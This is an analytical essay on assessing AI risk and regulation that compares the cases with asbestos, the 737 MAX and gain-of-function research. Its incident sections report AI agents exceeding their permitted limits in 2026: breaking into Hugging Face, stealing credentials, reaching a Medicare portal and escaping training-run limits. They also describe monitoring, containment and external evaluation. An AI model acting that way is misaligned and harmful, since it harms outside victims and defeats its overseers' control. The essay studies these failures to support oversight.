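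| Loss if flawed | Use now | Wait for a test that finds half of flaws | Wait for a test that finds 90% of flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 40 | 56 | 76 |
| 900 | 0 | 36 | 72 |
| 5,000 | −410 | 0 (refuse whatever the test finds) | 31 |

When the loss is 5,000, a test that misses half of all flaws is useless, because a technology that passes it is still too dangerous to approve. A test could lead to approval only if it finds more than about 84% of flaws. The required figure would be far higher for a possible extinction, so option value is a good reason for a government to fund better tests rather than rely on weak ones.

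The example leaves out any permanent harm from delay, such as the deaths of patients who needed the technology. Officials would have to subtract that harm from the value of waiting.

### Acemoglu and Lensman on gradual adoption

Governments can also allow a technology in some places and not in others. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a technology that makes many industries more productive but may turn out to be harmful. Society gradually learns whether it is. In their model, the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later.

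Suppose, for example, that officials initially think there is a 20% chance that the technology is harmful. If it is, there is a 30% chance each year that the harm becomes obvious. Each year without obvious harm lowers their estimate, to about 15% after one year, 4% after five and 1% after nine. An industry should adopt the technology when the estimated probability of harm multiplied by the possible damage is less than the benefit.

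| Use | Possible damage, if the benefit is 1 | Belief must fall below | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating documents | 4 | 25% | At once |
| Scheduling hospital operations | 20 | 5% | After 5 years |
| Running a power grid | 100 | 1% | After 9 years |

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, faster improvement in a technology can justify adopting it more slowly. This happens when the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, because a more powerful system can then do more harm if it goes wrong. Firms that don't pay for all the damage they cause won't adopt the technology at the right pace on their own. One rule for every industry helps but is generally not enough, since a rule mild enough for translators may be too weak for a power grid.

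The result depends on damage that people can't fully reverse. In the paper's online appendix, the formula for which industries should adopt the technology includes a term for this irreversibility, and as that term approaches zero, the case for waiting disappears. For example, if every power company could switch back as soon as something went wrong, none would have a reason to wait. The case for waiting is also weaker if the damage doesn't grow with the technology's productivity.

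Gans (2024) considers the case where the harms of AI become visible only when people use it. Delay then teaches them nothing, and faster adoption may be better because it exposes problems sooner. His argument is strongest when people can reverse adoption. If they can't, learning by use means that somebody suffers the harm first, which no government could accept for a harm that might kill everyone. A system that behaves well until it is powerful would undermine the arguments for both learning by waiting and learning by use, since years without visible harm would not show that it was safe.

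### Where the choice of rule decides the policy

The rules mostly lead to the same choice on inexpensive precautions. If a life is valued at $10 million, a delay that lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 10,000 is worth $330 billion to Americans alone. Independent tests, incident reports and a gradual release that starts with low-risk uses cost far less, so an ordinary cost-benefit analyst should support them if they reduce the danger even slightly. A supporter of light regulation who trusts cost-benefit analysis can't easily reject them as too expensive. Someone who fears ruin would want at least these precautions, which also produce the information that makes waiting worthwhile.

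The decision rules stop agreeing when the only effective precaution is to give up the technology. Suppose an AI would raise growth to 10% a year but carry a one-time chance of extinction that further testing can't reduce. The answers below use Jones's cutoffs and, for maximin, assume that society can bear what it would lose by refusing the AI.

| Rule | Chance of 0.01% | Chance of 3% | Chance of 40% |
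|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit analysis, γ = 2 | Build | Build | Refuse |
| Cost-benefit analysis, γ = 3 | Build | Refuse | Refuse |
| Cost-benefit analysis, γ = 3, and AI halves the death rate | Build | Build | Refuse |
| Ruin argument | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Maximin | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

If a better estimate moved the risk from 3% to 0.01% or 40%, a cost-benefit analyst would know what to decide. The new estimate would not change the decision of someone who accepts the ruin argument, as long as the danger stayed realistic. At 3%, the analyst's decision depends on whether γ is 2 or 3 and on how much longer people would live. Economists regularly use both values of γ, so two of them could give a minister opposite advice based on the same forecast.

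## Whether a mistake can be noticed and undone in time

A minister who gets opposite advice from two economists may allow the technology for now and change course if it does harm. Most reformist assessment relies on being able to do this. The first judgement can be wrong, as long as somebody notices the harm, traces it to its cause and stops it. Regulators did this with the 737 MAX after two crashes, but Vioxx stayed on sale for five years.

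People can correct a mistake only if they can stop the harm before it becomes permanent. Yearly water tests can catch a leak that would take ten years to poison a well, but they are too infrequent for one that would take a week.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, many people depend on it, and changing it has become slow and expensive.

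*Technology Assessment 2.0* (Lin, 2011) cites Collingridge and uses genetically modified crops to show how dependent farming can become on a new technology. Modified varieties made up 80% of the corn and 92% of the soybeans planted in the United States. Yet only about a quarter of Americans favoured putting such ingredients in food, and most wrongly believed they had never eaten any. If a serious fault appeared in these crops, farmers would have to replace most of their corn and soybean seed, though the figures are not evidence that the crops are harmful.

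Lin's suggested remedies include assurance bonds for technologies with uncertain effects. A developer would typically deposit money and get it back if no harm appeared. The deposit would pay for some repairs and give the developer a reason to look for problems, but no company could post a bond large enough to cover a global catastrophe.

Collingridge wanted governments to choose options they could correct cheaply and quickly, and to keep watching for mistakes after the decision, because he didn't expect better forecasting to solve the problem. For example, a hospital that buys a program to read X-rays can drop the program within a week if it has kept its radiologists, but it may need years to replace them if it has dismissed them.

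This resembles Wildavsky's trial and error, but Collingridge also advised against technologies whose design makes trial and error impractical. A government following his advice could therefore refuse a design that nobody had shown to be dangerous.

### A century of warnings about asbestos

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) is the second of two volumes on how governments responded to signs of danger. The first, published in 2001, reviewed a selection of hazards to see whether people could have acted early enough to prevent harm, and drew twelve lessons. Slides from CHE (2013), a network concerned with health and the environment, list the questions for each case: when the first plausible warning came, what people did with it, and the pros and cons of acting.

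Asbestos was one of the first volume's cases. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was harming workers. In 1906 a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among workers at an asbestos textile factory. British officials reviewed the evidence in 1911 and 1917 and decided it didn't justify further action. In 1930 a government study found scarred lungs in about a quarter of 363 workers, and rules on factory dust followed a year later.

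Those rules left out most people who worked with asbestos outside the factories. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll showed that long-serving asbestos workers had about ten times the usual risk of lung cancer. By 1960 doctors in South Africa had found mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, in people who had only lived near the mines. Britain banned blue and brown asbestos in 1985 and white asbestos in 1999.

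The first rules came 33 years after Deane's warning and the full ban 101 years after it. Mesothelioma usually appears decades after a person breathes in the fibres, so it still kills more than 2,000 people a year in Britain despite the ban. The 2001 volume cites a Dutch estimate that a ban in the Netherlands in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared 34,000 people and saved €19 billion.

So people noticed the harm fairly early. Most of the delay came afterwards, while officials waited for proof, which was hard to get because the disease developed slowly.

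Governments acted much faster on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Scientists warned about them in 1974, and governments agreed to restrict them in 1987. But the chemicals last so long in the air that scientists don't expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover until about 2066.

### False alarms and the choice of cases

A history of ignored warnings could mislead if most warnings are wrong. In a chapter of the European Environment Agency's second volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reviewed 88 cases that critics of regulation had called false alarms. They judged that only four were false alarms: a feared swine flu epidemic in 1976, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of American corn. In the others, they found that the danger was real, scientists were still debating it, or governments had never acted on the alarm.

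A false alarm can also do permanent harm. The US government vaccinated about 45 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and the vaccine gave roughly 1 in 100,000 of them a nerve disorder that can paralyse or kill.

BusinessGreen's *Evidence backs greater role for environmental 'precautionary principle'* reported the finding as evidence that scientists' early alarms are rarely false. The count supports the narrower claim that critics' lists of false alarms contain few clear ones. Unresolved cases don't count for either side. To find out how often warnings are wrong, a researcher would have to collect every warning from a given year, such as 1970, and follow them all, including those now forgotten.

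The main case studies have a similar weakness, because the agency mostly chose hazards that had turned out to be serious. Readers learn about Lucy Deane but not about the inspectors who worried about harmless dusts. The first volume's editors said they had asked industry for examples of false alarms and received none solid enough to use. Wildavsky chose cases differently for *But Is It True?* (1995) and found weak evidence behind many of the environmental scares he examined. Meynen's 2013 review, *Late lessons from early warnings*, which shares the report's title, recommends the second volume but objects that it treats each hazard in a separate chapter.

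This criticism doesn't change the asbestos dates, which are good evidence that governments can take decades to act on a correct warning. But officials can't use those dates to tell which of today's warnings are correct.

### The 2026 incidents as tests of detection

AI agents acted outside their permitted limits several times in 2026, and some of the dates are public. The most detailed record is of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on that incident.

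| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to a running test, and they advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After a second alert, OpenAI takes the affected system offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
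| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects it to Hugging Face and begins containment |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Someone at OpenAI saw a sign of trouble more than six weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, and the first alert came two weeks before it. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand how significant the agents' behaviour was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response.

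Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Willison (2026) adds in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and found they had already been cancelled.

The break-in at Hugging Face was contained nine days after it began. That was too late to prevent the attack, which took three days, but soon enough to repair much of the damage. According to The Record, the company found that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal data and several credentials, and it found no sign of tampering with public models. A company can replace its credentials but can't make copied private code secret again.

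The Australian case took longer. In June an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it in September. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* puts the gap between the breach and the notice to Australia at 84 days. Better monitoring would shorten the time OpenAI took to discover the breach, and a legal deadline for telling victims would shorten the time it then took to notify Australia.

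The TechRadar article also reports that a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police went unnoticed for 72 days, and that Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model. The article's writer co-founded a security company and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but the long delays involve several developers.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) did much better with an incident of its own. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says its security team detected unusual data transfers during a test on 28 July. According to CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment*, the institute contained the incident within about an hour. That hour seems to run from the first alert, so the agents may have been acting for longer. AISI examined 122 test runs and found 19 actions involving real people or organisations, in 10 of the runs.

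These delays are tiny compared with those for asbestos. The average is probably too low, because it leaves out incidents that nobody has found yet. The four companies had disclosed about 30 incidents by October, while the TechRadar writer has counted over 80.

### Harm before any release review

The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a review before sale would not have covered it.

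METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) had already argued that tests before release can't catch a model that misbehaves during training or while its developer's own staff are using it. It pointed out that laboratories have to secure dangerous pathogens long before anyone makes a product from them. Companies can also use a model internally before the public hears of it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview for at least six weeks.

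The British government's experts now hold a similar view. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, argues that progress in AI has outpaced several of the practices used to manage its risks, especially because risks now emerge during development itself. AISI wants to help the industry agree on better practices, not impose requirements.

The American response is also voluntary. On 16 October, three US agencies published ten practices for companies that train or test advanced agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that companies should expect agents to find weaknesses in their controls, be able to stop an agent quickly, and start or resume work only when their leaders are satisfied with the assessed risk. The agencies also define "near miss" so that companies can learn from events that almost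 became incidents. The TechRadar writer objects that the document is meant for the companies running the agents, and that none of the outside victims was running the agents when it was hit.

If METR's post counts as the first plausible warning, the break-in came 18 months after it and the American guidance 21 months after it. The guidance came much faster than the first asbestos rules, which took 33 years to follow Deane's report. But the asbestos rules were compulsory, unlike the guidance, and METR's choice of subject looks prescient partly because of later events. California, New York and the EU already expect developers to plan for the risks of internal use, though a plan doesn't help much if staff see an alert and let the test continue.

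### Why nobody can recall released weights

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can correct some mistakes after release by adding a filter, closing a customer's account or switching the model off. If it publishes the weights, it can take down its download page and offer a safer version, but it can't delete the copies people already have or make anyone install the new one.

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't solve this. *Beyond the Binary* warns that users can get around built-in safeguards by training the model again. A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the data before training the model. In October, AISI (2026) reported that this filtering was effective for open models that work with proteins, though it would not necessarily survive further training by a user.

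Governments have some time before an ability reaches open models. The same institute found that recent open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If a company discovered a danger in its newest closed model 84 days after release, the length of the Australian delay, defenders would have between about five weeks and four months before an open model of similar ability appeared. A large hospital might be able to fix its most important systems in that time, but a small one might not.

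Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that a central monitoring service has helped cut the time the British government takes to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. Repairing software faults that quickly could make open release tolerable. Fast repair would be much less useful against a model that helped someone make a pathogen, because nobody can make a population immune that quickly.

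Publishing a model's weights also lets outside researchers look for faults the developer missed, so it may help people notice a problem sooner, even though it makes reversal harder. Most released models will never do anything that needs reversing, but a developer has to identify the few that might before it publishes their weights.

### Pauses and calls to slow down

Developers and governments tried to gain time in 2026, mostly after something had gone wrong. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September another of its agents got past the limits on a training run. OpenAI then paused much of the other work on its most capable models and said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several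 weeks during the summer.

The new escape came less than five weeks after the August announcement. The first pause may have prevented other incidents, but two weeks were clearly not enough to fix the whole problem.

Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, argued that the whole industry should slow down. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that developers coordinate how fast they advance, and that countries cooperate. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" also called for a slowdown. Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. These evaluators might notice trouble sooner, but they don't slow development. Coordination between developers and cooperation between countries might slow it, but no company can bring about either alone.

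In October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for developers to keep new frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first, under independent oversight, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The AI researcher Yann LeCun did not sign, and has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures. If he is right, ordinary engineering should stop them from recurring. The September escape is weak evidence against that, since it is only one repeat.

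AISI has published the clearest account of how it used a pause in testing. It stopped its riskiest hacking tests after the July incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October AISI had restricted agents' internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them. It then resumed most of its work. The pause was long enough for AISI to improve containment before it published, on 23 October, its analysis of why one of the models had behaved as it did in the incident.

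### What people can learn by waiting

The case for delay is that investigators need time and a system that doesn't change while they study it. OpenAI, with help from outside groups, took five weeks from its first public statement to publish a technical report. If a company trains a new model every few months, its staff may still be explaining one model's behaviour when the next is put into use. A pause gives them time to finish and to test a repair before they rely on it.

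Joshua Gans's argument for learning through use counts against a pause, because an agent that is switched off produces no near misses to learn from. Rivals may also keep working during it. If open models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones, a two-month pause by the leading developers could use up 29% to 50% of their lead. And if companies keep buying chips while they wait, the first model they train afterwards may be a bigger step up from the last, with fewer models in between to learn from.

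These objections are strongest against a pause with no stated purpose. AISI paused testing to make three changes, then resumed most tests. A pause until "AI is safe" specifies no experiment to run and has no obvious end. The earlier calculation about waiting supports this, because the value of a delay depended on how likely a test was to find the flaw.

A delay can also be useful even if nobody learns anything new during it. For example, a hospital can use the time to fix weaknesses it already knows about, but only if it has the staff and money to do so.

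### What record would support each view

Better records of detection and repair could help settle the disagreement about how to regulate AI.

| View | Record that would support it |
|---|---|
| Extend established risk assessment | Near misses predict the serious incidents that follow, and developers who act on them have fewer |
| Rely on existing regulators and recovery | Developers find most incidents within hours, victims hear within days, and repaired faults rarely recur |
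| Require proof of safety first | Victims often find the harm before the developer does, and a review beforehand could have found the weakness |
| Refuse or halt | Incidents grow more serious faster than detection improves, or agents learn to hide or leave copies that nobody can shut down |

AISI's one-hour response fits the second row. The Hugging Face case fits the third row better, because the victim noticed first and OpenAI had already seen warning signs. It also gives some support to the first row, since near misses came before the serious incident.

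A useful record of an incident would include the dates when it began, when the first sign appeared, when somebody understood it, when it stopped and when the victims were told. Few of the 2026 disclosures include all of these. The scientists who wrote in October want an international registry of significant incidents that would eventually be public. Britain's AI minister has promised to amend a cybersecurity bill so that it covers the reporting of serious incidents and near misses.

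## Who carries out the assessment and whether it can stop a project

Better incident records will protect people only if someone who reads them can make a developer stop. The American aviation regulator had that power over the Boeing 737 MAX but failed to use it in time, and that failure began with who did the assessment.

### Boeing's approval of its own design

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify every new airliner, but it has too few engineers to check a whole design. It therefore lets some of the manufacturer's employees approve parts of the design on its behalf. Boeing paid and managed about 1,500 people who did this work, and some 40 FAA staff oversaw them.

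The 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor showed that the nose was too high. Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would react correctly within about four seconds. That rating allowed the software to rely on a single sensor. But in 2012 one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. A committee of the House of Representatives reported in 2020 that at least four of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this test, and it found no sign that any of them had told the agency. Boeing also made the software about four times as powerful during development, and the US Transportation Department's inspector general found that key FAA engineers didn't know about the change.

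After the first crash, in October 2018, the FAA itself estimated that without a repair the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, and the second crash killed 157 people the following March. Delegation helps explain how the fault got through certification, but not why the FAA kept the planes in service when it had this estimate and the power to act on it.

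In 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve each Boeing employee who acts on the agency's behalf, and it allowed fines for managers who put pressure on those employees. Congress still let the FAA delegate work to Boeing, since the agency couldn't do all of it.

### The assessment of gain-of-function research

In gain-of-function research, biologists alter a microbe in ways that may make it more dangerous, usually to learn which natural strains to worry about. The US government stopped funding such work on influenza and two coronaviruses in October 2014. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had paid for much of it, then hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits of the research.

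Gryphon's 2016 report ran to more than 1,000 pages. Laboratories keep few records of human error, so its analysts mostly compared altered strains with natural ones and put less weight on absolute probabilities. They described the benefits in words. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who study biological risk, later summarised the absolute figures as a yearly chance of between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 1,000 that an accident in an American laboratory would start a pandemic. Gryphon thought deliberate misuse was about as serious a risk as accidents. If a pandemic killed 10 million people (an invented figure), accidents alone would cause between 200 and 10,000 expected deaths a year, a range wide enough for an official to defend either banning the research or funding it.

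The government's biosecurity advisers used the report to recommend extra review for a small class of experiments. The health department adopted such a review in December 2017, and NIH lifted the pause. Over the next five years the reviewers considered only a handful of projects. A broader policy was due to take effect in May 2025, but that month President Trump issued an order that again stopped federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The order gave officials 120 days to write a replacement, but they missed the deadline.

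Policy followed the assessment in singling out a few kinds of experiment, but none of the policies from 2017 to 2025 set a maximum acceptable chance of a pandemic. The White House imposed both halts, the first before the assessment existed and the second nine years after it. The halts covered only federal money, so a privately funded laboratory could continue its work.

### Five tests for the assessment of AI

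The FAA had legal power and a demanding safety standard, but it lacked crucial facts. Gryphon published its analysis in full but had no standard to apply and no power to refuse anything. An assessor of AI could fail in either way, so it is worth asking about each arrangement:

- Access: can the assessor examine the models, the records and the staff?
- Independence: could an unwelcome finding cost the assessor money or future access?
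- Publication: can outsiders read the result?
- Fixed standard: has somebody other than the developer decided in advance what is too dangerous?
- Power to halt: can the assessor stop the work or the release?

| | Access | Independence | Publication | Fixed standard | Power to halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Compulsory | Public regulator | No general duty to publish tests | General duties, with limits that developers set | Yes, for models on the EU market |
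| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary | Public body that relies on goodwill | Some results | None | None |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary, up to 30 days before release | Government agencies | Framework is secret | Unknown | None in the order itself |
| California's SB 53 | Summaries and incident reports | State officials, using companies' own accounts | Frameworks yes, incident reports no | The developer's own framework | None before release |
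| White House accord | Whatever the company grants | Company teams and an outside evaluator | No legal duty | The company's own controls | None |

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its officials can demand documents, and they can test a model themselves or appoint independent experts to test it. If they find a serious risk, they can require the developer to reduce it, restrict the model or withdraw the model from the European market. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

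These are formally the strongest powers in the table. But the Code of Practice lets each company define acceptable risk, so an official who wanted to withdraw a model would have no agreed limit to cite. The Act also generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. The Commission would therefore have much less control over an internal prototype like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

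### Britain's dependence on goodwill

AISI has more experience of testing frontier models than most governments. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of weaknesses in models before release. But no law makes developers cooperate, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI depends on the companies' goodwill.

That goodwill looked doubtful in September. The White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI tested them, "because they're American companies", according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. By 11 October the White House had reversed its decision, according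 to press reports cited in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026).

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express quotes him as saying that a country that relies on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

AISI used its access to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the later GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest simulated company network, which has no deliberately planted weakness. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that both models broke in on every completed run, while an earlier OpenAI model had failed every time. The network was only a simulation and AISI had the models' cyber safeguards switched off, but companies that defend real networks could still read the warning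 and act on it.

The government has promised AISI another £120 million, which will pay for more tests but won't oblige anyone to submit a model. When the British committee listed ten gaps in the law, it proposed a regulator that would have the power to make submission compulsory.

### The secret American review

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It asks AI companies to give the government access to powerful new models for up to 30 days before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the order gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch.

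In practice the review has been less voluntary than that. A group led by the National Security Agency wrote the framework, and the White House decided to keep it secret. While the group was still working, the government used export controls to shut down Anthropic's newest models for 19 days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) says the process rested on official pressure and on companies' judgement that resisting would be worse for them than complying. In October the framework was still unpublished, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system whose coverage was unclear.

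The American government has therefore shown that it can halt a model. But outsiders can't tell whether an assessment justified the halt, and companies can't know beforehand which findings would lead to another halt. A secret standard also makes favouritism hard to detect. De Mooy writes that roughly 100 organisations had access to restricted models under unpublished criteria, and that the administration reportedly told the government's AI testing centre to stop publishing its assessments.

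### State laws and the White House accord

Since January, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Developers must follow their own frameworks, but the law sets no particular standard for what these contain. They must report incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains that developers also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which gives the state some information about unreleased models.

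ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies do what they promised. It has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

The Carnegie Endowment, an American research organisation, takes a more favourable view of SB 53 in *Trust but Verify* (2026). It argues that AI changes too fast for lawmakers to know which detailed rules would work, and that SB 53 should produce the evidence they need for later laws. It still wants California to build its capacity for independent evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. This is a fair defence of SB 53 as a first law, though the law gives the public little protection in the meantime.

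The report also shows how small this field is. By the time Carnegie published it in November, one of its writers had joined Anthropic, another had gone to the California office that receives the incident reports, and one of its advisers, Dean Ball, had joined OpenAI. These moves make complete independence hard to find among people who know the subject, though they don't discredit the report.

Illinois followed with SB 315, which requires audits from 2028. Audits address ARI's complaint about California, because somebody will have to check a company's claims before a scandal. But an auditor who tests a company against its own framework can show only that the company followed it, and the framework may still permit too much risk. Companies may also release several generations of models before the first audit.

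Courts can also intervene. On 16 November California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company had created a public nuisance and broken the state's unfair competition law. He wants a judge to order changes in its practices and make it give up the resulting profits, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has found. Unlike an evaluator's report, a court order would bind the company, but it would come long after the attack.

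Six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says it covers internal controls, a company team that checks them, outside evaluation and board oversight. Nobody can enforce the accord directly. In *What’s In A Name* (2026), another law firm, Arnold & Porter, thinks such commitments may gradually shape what courts regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign.

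### Two decisions by developers about their own models

Since outsiders can rarely stop a release, most of the decisions fall to the developers. Two from 2026 point in opposite directions.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed the company to pausing if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Under Version 3, in force since 24 February 2026, Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The company argues that a careful developer that stops alone may only let a careless one take the lead. That may well be true, but the new version removes the pledge in a close race, where it mattered most because a company then has the strongest reason to continue. Anthropic also needed no one's permission to make the change.

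OpenAI, on the other hand, shelved a planned release, The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September. GPT-6.1 Astra was due out in October, but in internal tests it didn't reliably stay within the limits its users had authorised. OpenAI had also restricted a model earlier in the year. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff using a long-running model saw failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests and then restored limited use.

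In these cases, a developer acted on its own bad results at some commercial cost. They are weaker evidence that it would do so whenever safety and profit conflict, because customers don't want an agent that ignores its instructions, and OpenAI was already under investigation after the Hugging Face attack, so another escape could have cost it more than a delay would. A developer might find it harder to withhold a model that worked well for every customer but carried a small chance of disaster for everyone else.

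### Whether outside evaluators have moved in

In September, both companies promised to bring in outside evaluators, who were to have much the same access as employees. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that these evaluators need to see how a company monitors its agents and responds to alarms, and to examine its unfinished models.

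Anthropic began first, and by 15 October six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They still can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

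Its other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit checking the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in a tier whose members need the company's approval to publish. Accenture, a consultancy, has commercial ties to Anthropic, which pays for its work. The two already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they examine, but other evaluators have argued in an open letter that nobody with significant commercial ties to a laboratory should evaluate it.

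OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November:

- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, to find out whether models secretly work against their developers.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, and expects to test the company's monitoring too.
- Transluce has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.
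- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, said that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the staff's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This is a serious limit. At Boeing, only a few employees knew the important fact, and employees who know about a problem may not want a manager to hear them describe it.

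The terms do protect Apollo in some ways. OpenAI may ask it to remove information for being confidential, but not for being unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but if OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so publicly. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and concludes that the scheme is welcome but doesn't fulfil Altman's promise. OpenAI replies that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

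By the end of November, Anthropic had done most of what it offered, with one evaluator, and OpenAI had done part of what it offered. Neither company has given an evaluator the power to stop any project.

### Knowledge and speed

The best argument for self-assessment is that developers know most about their own systems and can act on a problem the same day. Outsiders need time to learn. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total, and there was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. In their own report they described those agents as having much worse judgement than human researchers, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement.)

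But knowledge doesn't help if the people who have it keep quiet or misunderstand it. Boeing knew more about MCAS than the FAA did, and OpenAI's staff saw warnings before the Hugging Face attack. The investigators had six days, which is also a reason to give outsiders longer access, as Anthropic has now done for METR. The need for speed is a good reason to let a developer stop its own model without waiting for permission, but not to let it decide alone when to start again.

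### Security and secrecy

Governments have a reasonable case for some secrecy. A published test might show attackers which weaknesses to look for, and a model's hacking ability may be useful to a country's own intelligence services. Semafor adds that the White House may have little to hide, because the science of testing these models is immature. On that view, the review mostly gives the government early notice of what is coming and does not show that a model is safe.

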